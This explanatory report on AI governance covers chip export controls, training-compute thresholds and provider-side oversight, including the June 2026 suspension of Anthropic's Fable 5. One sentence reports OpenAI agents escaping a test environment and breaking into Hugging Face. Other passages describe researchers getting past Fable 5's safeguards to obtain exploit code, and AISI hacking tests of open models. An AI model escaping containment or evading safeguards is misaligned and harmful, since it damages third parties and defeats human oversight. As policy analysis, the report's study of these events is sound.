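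Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, but the Greek and Salt Typhoon break-ins into telephone networks support the general point. But the risk depends on what the mechanism can do. An intruder who took over a system that only measures distance would learn roughly where chips were, while one who took over a remote off-switch might be able to shut down data centres around the world. Location verification also doesn't need to reveal what a customer is running on a chip.

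China distrusts the United States, so it sees a risk from the US government as well as from criminals. No security design can remove that distrust while the United States controls the mechanism. Even mild forms of tracking, however secure, may therefore encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls point to the widening gap between American and Chinese chips. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's and could be 17 times more powerful by 2027. He attributes much of the gap to American and allied controls. The bottlenecks in printing and memory suggest he is right, since both involve equipment or parts that China wanted to buy and couldn't.

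Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, have argued that tighter controls push China to replace American chips faster, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that officials can't track chips on a large scale, that allies have often had looser rules, and that American companies lose sales. It also cites DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese developers can adapt to having less compute.

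China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, which weakens the argument about dependence. It made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in the 2010s, and in 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip just after the United States had allowed sales to resume. But the controls did change demand among Chinese companies. Many preferred Nvidia's chips, and Huawei gained customers it would have struggled to win in an open market. India similarly began developing its Param computers after the United States attached strict conditions to selling it a Cray supercomputer.

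*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how two American policies would affect the United States' lead over China in compute. Under the transactional policy, the United States would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, it would act against smuggling and rented access and withdraw the H200 licences. The estimates compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

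| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger American lead whether Chinese chip production grows slowly or quickly, but they make far more difference if it grows slowly. The two sides disagree about whether the policy affects that growth. If strict controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. Strict controls would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027, which matters most to people who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, partly because the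 US government fears Chinese retaliation.

A large lead in compute also does not guarantee an equally large lead in AI. Goujon and colleagues rate China and the G7 group as level in AI models, even though the G7 group dominates chips and cloud computing. That rating is probably generous to China, whose best models have tended to trail the leading American ones by some months. But that gap is small for a country with a fraction of the chips. Part of the explanation is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

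## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

The European Union and several American states use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. This worked well while the most capable models also took the most compute to train. But the compute needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold a year. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than the threshold in the American laws. A compute threshold is still easy to apply as a first filter, but any fixed number goes out of date quickly.

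### How to estimate training compute

Language models learn by predicting text, which software first breaks into short pieces called tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

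The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 chips ran for about 54 days in the main training run. At their full rated speed for 16-bit numbers, they could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and they actually did about 35 per cent of that. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have had to guess that percentage. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips are rated twice as fast, so the outsider could easily have been wrong by another factor of two.

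A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. A compute threshold also leaves out small companies, because training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million, and with 10²⁵ about $16 million, at $2 an hour for each chip and DeepSeek's 35 per cent utilisation.

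### Thresholds in force and proposed

The American threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was probably more than any model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
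|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties began August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | 10²⁶ | Proposed |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A company can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Companies with covered models have to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

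The three state laws all deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's *SB 53* includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the training compute total, along with the original training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. The California law places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

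Congress has several competing proposals. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July one of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By October another draft was circulating, which set a threshold of 10²⁵. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had written it and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

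### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose the compute needed for some fixed ability falls *r*-fold each year. After *t* years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ. It reaches 10²⁵ when *r*ᵗ = 10, which means:

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *r*

| Yearly fall (*r*) | Basis of the estimate | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Very small models, 2019–2025 | 3.6 years | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
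| 3 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | Scores on many benchmarks | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 | Later models catching up with earlier ones | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10²² |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more powerful AI. The threefold figure goes back to 2024, when Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

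The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Measuring progress over several years is difficult because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that the score of model *m* on test *b* follows one formula:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the test's difficulty. A model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and α_b sets how steep it is. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model on a single scale, so researchers can compare the compute behind equally capable models from different years. But a single number doesn't fully describe a model's ability. Some Claude models, for example, did better at programming than the formula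 predicted and worse on a test that used images.

Aaron Scher got the 60-fold figure in 2025 by estimating how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. A few models account for much of the result, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement in efficiency. Without these models, Scher's method would probably give a figure much closer to the other estimates.

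The lowest figure is calculated from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or a little under two per year.

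One reason for such a low figure may be that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. The formula above assumes the same rate of improvement at every size. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP may be quick, since both are large runs, but a further fall to 10²² FLOP could take much longer than the formula predicts.

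The best-supported estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to six each year, or tenfold every 1.3 to 2.1 years. Biden's 2023 order set the American threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. At those rates, an ability that needed that much compute then would need only 4 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026, just over three years later. The states copied the threshold, but it now corresponds to a far more capable model than it did in 2023, a change called proxy drift.

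### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent gains in capability, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude.

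Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If so, the states' threshold could miss a leading company's models indefinitely.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, gave the same figure that day and explained what it meant for lawmakers. Anthropic had called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

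backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the earlier training. Anthropic therefore didn't get below 10²⁶ by leaving out a stage that California's law counts.

In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from chip counts and prices, guesses that Anthropic's most powerful series, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that did use more than 10²⁶. He earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks the number may be about a quarter of that. He would halve the number of chips, and also halve their speed on the assumption that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An outsider would have faced the same uncertainty with DeepSeek.

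If Nesov is right, California's law still covers Anthropic as a company, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below the threshold.

McCandlish said that relying on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ had already left one serious incident outside California's AI safety law. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A lower compute threshold might not have made the break-in reportable, though, because the law requires a report when a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.

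Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, as Sacks's complaint suggests, and a lower threshold would subject smaller competitors to them. But the disclosure also gave those competitors useful information about how efficiently Anthropic trains, and it supported regulating more of Anthropic's own models. The burden of a 10²⁵ threshold on start-ups would depend largely on whether the law also exempts companies with little revenue.

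### Too few models, or too many?

While Anthropic worries that the threshold covers too few models, other researchers expect it to cover too many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They forecast these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Middle forecast | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
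| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world would use for AI, assuming it would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Their projection could be too low, because their database leaves out many obscure models. It could also be too high if other companies, like Anthropic, now put more of their compute into experiments and less into any single training run.

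These forecasts and the Anthropic disclosure are compatible because a threshold can serve two purposes. Regulators who want to watch the few leading models need a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, which have grown four- to fivefold a year, while those who want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability need one that falls as efficiency improves. Suppose both thresholds start at 10²⁶, the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year. After two years, the rising threshold is 2 × 10²⁷ and the falling one is 2.8 × 10²⁴, more than 700 times lower.

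The hundreds of models in the forecast will be ordinary only compared with the best models of 2028. At the better-supported rates of progress, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that year will be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, or more so. It will be just as dangerous even if other companies have better models by then, unless people have learned to defend against it. There may also be too many such models to oversee. Goodman and colleagues, writing about controls on fast computers, looked for a gap between what is too common to control and what is dangerous, and having too many dangerous models to oversee would close that gap.

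Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small agency could manage. But the threshold would rise with each new largest run, so a new model could fall below it despite having the same abilities as one covered the year before.

### Ability gained after training

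All these thresholds count operations during training. Since 2024 developers have also made models much more capable by letting them work longer on each question. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every step uses inference compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

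Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how much this changed. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137. The state laws include reinforcement learning in their training totals, so some of the compute behind these gains counts towards the threshold, but the compute that a reasoning model uses to answer questions does not.

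Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two ways that models benefit from more inference compute. Some models improve only until they use as much compute on a task as they ever did in training. Others keep improving well beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation" and considers a newer development. Compute extrapolation makes safety testing much harder, because a model may fail at a dangerous task for a tester with a modest budget but succeed for a customer who spends a hundred times as much.

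Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor inference as well as training if inference can raise a model's abilities to dangerous levels. But he adds that this might take so much compute that only large data centres could provide it, and governments would already be monitoring those under his proposals. Dangerous uses of inference would therefore be harder to oversee if they needed little compute.

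Distillation can reproduce an ability with much less compute than it took to develop, because a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several small open-weight models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47 per cent. Much of the distilled model's ability came from R1, but a threshold that counts only the distilled model's own training compute leaves out the compute used to train R1.

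New York's legislators anticipated this problem in the bill they passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. But as computing gets cheaper, more distilled models could fall below that limit, and a regulator has to know which model supplied the training examples to apply the rule.

### Training across many sites

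Training usually takes place in one data centre because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. In a test with eight groups, the method produced a model as good as one trained in the usual way and needed about 500 times less communication.

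In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in several countries connected over the internet. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Large companies have trained much larger models across sites connected by their own fast links, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, using several data centres. A threshold applies to the total compute wherever the chips are, but overseers can rely less on the size of any one building to notice a large training run.

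### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. He assumes strict compute oversight, in which states forbid training runs above a threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other states check their compliance. He then lists 15 developments that could defeat such a system and rates how hard each would be to undo.

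| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and inference scaling; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that operates autonomously |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
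| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could do much of the research needed to build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either.

All five developments in the top row involve something people can copy. Nobody can withdraw a more efficient training method once researchers know it. A finished model is almost as hard to recall, because no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Barnett therefore thinks restraint has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, and governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return.

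Algorithmic progress is the hardest of these for Barnett's plan to handle. He says compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. A fast card might do about 3 × 10²¹ useful operations in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to six each year, it would take about six to nine years before a year on that card was enough to train an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. It will probably take longer, because many algorithmic improvements help small training runs less and a gaming card has little memory.

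To delay that day, Barnett would restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes distributed training easier. Governments might have to track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. He thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. This part of the plan is the most open to dispute. American officials tried to restrain encryption research in the 1970s and ended up with a voluntary scheme. Restricting AI research might be easier because the number of people who can advance the best models is still fairly small.

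The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and they depend on what a government wants to achieve. He acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments that are content with company safety reports or with lawsuits after something goes wrong. The laws in California and New York mostly take this approach. If they miss some models, regulators lose some reports, but a single missed model could make a ban fail completely.

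### The case for keeping compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only to find models that may be risky, and few supporters of thresholds ever claimed that compute measured danger. Under this proposal, the developer would notify the regulator, and tests would then determine which precautions the model needed. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. A first filter can tolerate a good many false alarms, because a company can show fairly easily that a model is harmless. Missed models are a bigger problem, because nobody looks at them again. That is a reason to set the threshold low, as Anthropic's proposal of 10²⁵ would do. By the arithmetic above, that threshold would keep the filter useful for one or two more years.

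In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of more efficient training. It lets more developers afford an ability that already exists, and it lets the developers with the most compute reach abilities that nobody had before. New dangers should therefore still tend to appear first at the companies with the largest budgets, which gives governments some time before others catch up. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 1.3 years to match what the leader can do now, assuming it has access to the same methods.

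Anthropic's disclosure weakens the link between a company's budget and the size of any one training run, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use much of it to try out ideas, produce training data and run reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how this works:

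software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli uses a model in which labour includes work done by AI, and doubling the compute for experiments without adding labour speeds up progress by about 37 per cent. The testing organisation METR had estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have wanted for its experiments, and argues that this favours rules on research compute. The model's exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on them.

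California is considering rules that would reach beyond the models above its threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a November 2026 state report that recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and the power to cap AI that develops its own successors. To enforce such a cap, a regulator would need to know how much compute a company devotes to all its research. That total is harder to calculate than the compute used in a single training run, because companies can use the same chips for experiments one day and for serving customers the next.

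## How much can be overseen through the companies that serve AI models?

A company that serves an AI model through an API can read every request, refuse it, or close the customer's account. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide within hours. Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Providers often don't know who is behind an account, and they can't see what people do with downloaded models. Outsiders see very little of what the companies do with their own unreleased models.

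### What a provider can see and do

A company's model has to process a customer's prompt to answer it, so encrypting the connection doesn't hide the text from the company. The company also has the customer's payment details, network address and past requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company uses this position. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation as it happens and stop the model from answering if something looks harmful. Because classifiers miss some dangerous requests, Anthropic sets them to block many that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin on Fable 5, its most powerful public model in June 2026, was wider than on any earlier model. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

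Other measures take longer. Anthropic's staff look for patterns across many conversations and ban accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company can demand proof of identity if an account shows signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, such as China or Russia. Anthropic also releases some models in stages. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts that in April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

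### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods matched those of the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. A Chinese studio ran over 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the members. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake members talked to at least 25,000 real users.

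An earlier study, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds were used to prepare attacks, for example to write malware. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. These figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to assess, so they don't measure how much misuse it missed.

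Some misuse is hard to recognise even when the provider can read every word. Each conversation on the dating apps looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the customer was deceiving people for money. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, largely with stated medical aims, in work that could also have produced weapons. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let most of this work through. The company banned the accounts because the researchers were in places it doesn't serve.

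A provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. The dating studio did this, using Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. Anthropic could connect these parts only by sharing what it found with the other companies.

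Anthropic found no misuse of Fable 5 or the Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months, and nobody could use it for nearly three weeks of that time.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

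Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

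Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Its other models kept running.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it said government testers had examined the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

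The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. The letter also treated using a model through an API as an export, although the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department had a plausible case for controlling a model's weights. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API, so controlling them wouldn't justify cutting off ordinary users. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

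Many companies that used the models for defence also objected. That Sunday, more than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex but did not cover Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 organisations, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's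 Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of security partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US institutions |
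| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become less useful.

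### Fast, but unable to tell users apart

The order blocked a technology much faster than the controls on chips did. The United States took about two years to investigate and blacklist Megaspeed, the company suspected of passing chips to China. Anthropic withdrew two models from users worldwide in an evening, which was possible because no customer had a copy.

However, the government wanted to exclude foreigners, and an API doesn't show who is foreign. Anthropic could see a customer's card and network address, but a French engineer in California may have American ones. Netscape had a similar problem with browser downloads in the 1990s.

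Passport checks on every account would solve only part of the problem. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that many people use a model indirectly, through an employer's internal tools or an agent that sends requests for them. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and perhaps of its customers' own customers. Standards for identifying agents, which the next section discusses, might eventually help.

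The letter of 26 June avoided the difficulty by approving whole organisations, regardless of their employees' nationality. Such a list is practical for a hundred institutions, but Anthropic says Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Models that anyone can download

An order like the one in June wouldn't work on an open-weight model, because people can run their own copies instead of using the API. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove any refusals the developer trained into it.

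How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran two tests on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. In "The Last Ones", it has to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

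| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. It completely took over a simulated company network once, which showed that it could attack a small, badly defended network on its own if somebody gave it a way in. A real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

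The table probably overstates the advantage that a closed model gives an attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets the models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker model that cooperates may therefore help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

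In AISI's tests, the best open models of 2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an ability that providers can monitor becomes available without monitoring. It could widen again, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026 and AISI doesn't know how soon open models will match them.

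Developers in the West use Chinese models. Anthropic found conversations with Chinese companies' models that had come through routing services, which pass requests to many models and are popular in the United States and Europe. A free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro also drew a surge of international developers. This shows demand, but not how many American companies rely on these models or run them on their own machines.

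Kimi K3 is so large that most people will need somebody else's hardware to run it. A company that hosts it could monitor its customers much as Anthropic does. But several companies can host the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one company's rules can move to another.

### Cheaper models and models on laptops

Price also gives ordinary customers a reason to leave the leading APIs. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. In another pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so they show what a customer would pay, not what the computing costs.

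Smaller models don't need a host. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. It has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and is presumably far less capable, but laptops will be able to run better models as efficiency improves. When somebody uses a model on a laptop, no other company receives the prompt, so a regulator would have to look at the device itself, as governments tried to do with encrypted messages.

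### Resold access

Some people hide their identity from the provider by buying API access through a reseller. The provider can still read the prompts, but its records show the reseller's account instead of the user's. Criminals also steal access from legitimate customers. One group used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and Anthropic's records would have shown that activity under the key owner's account.

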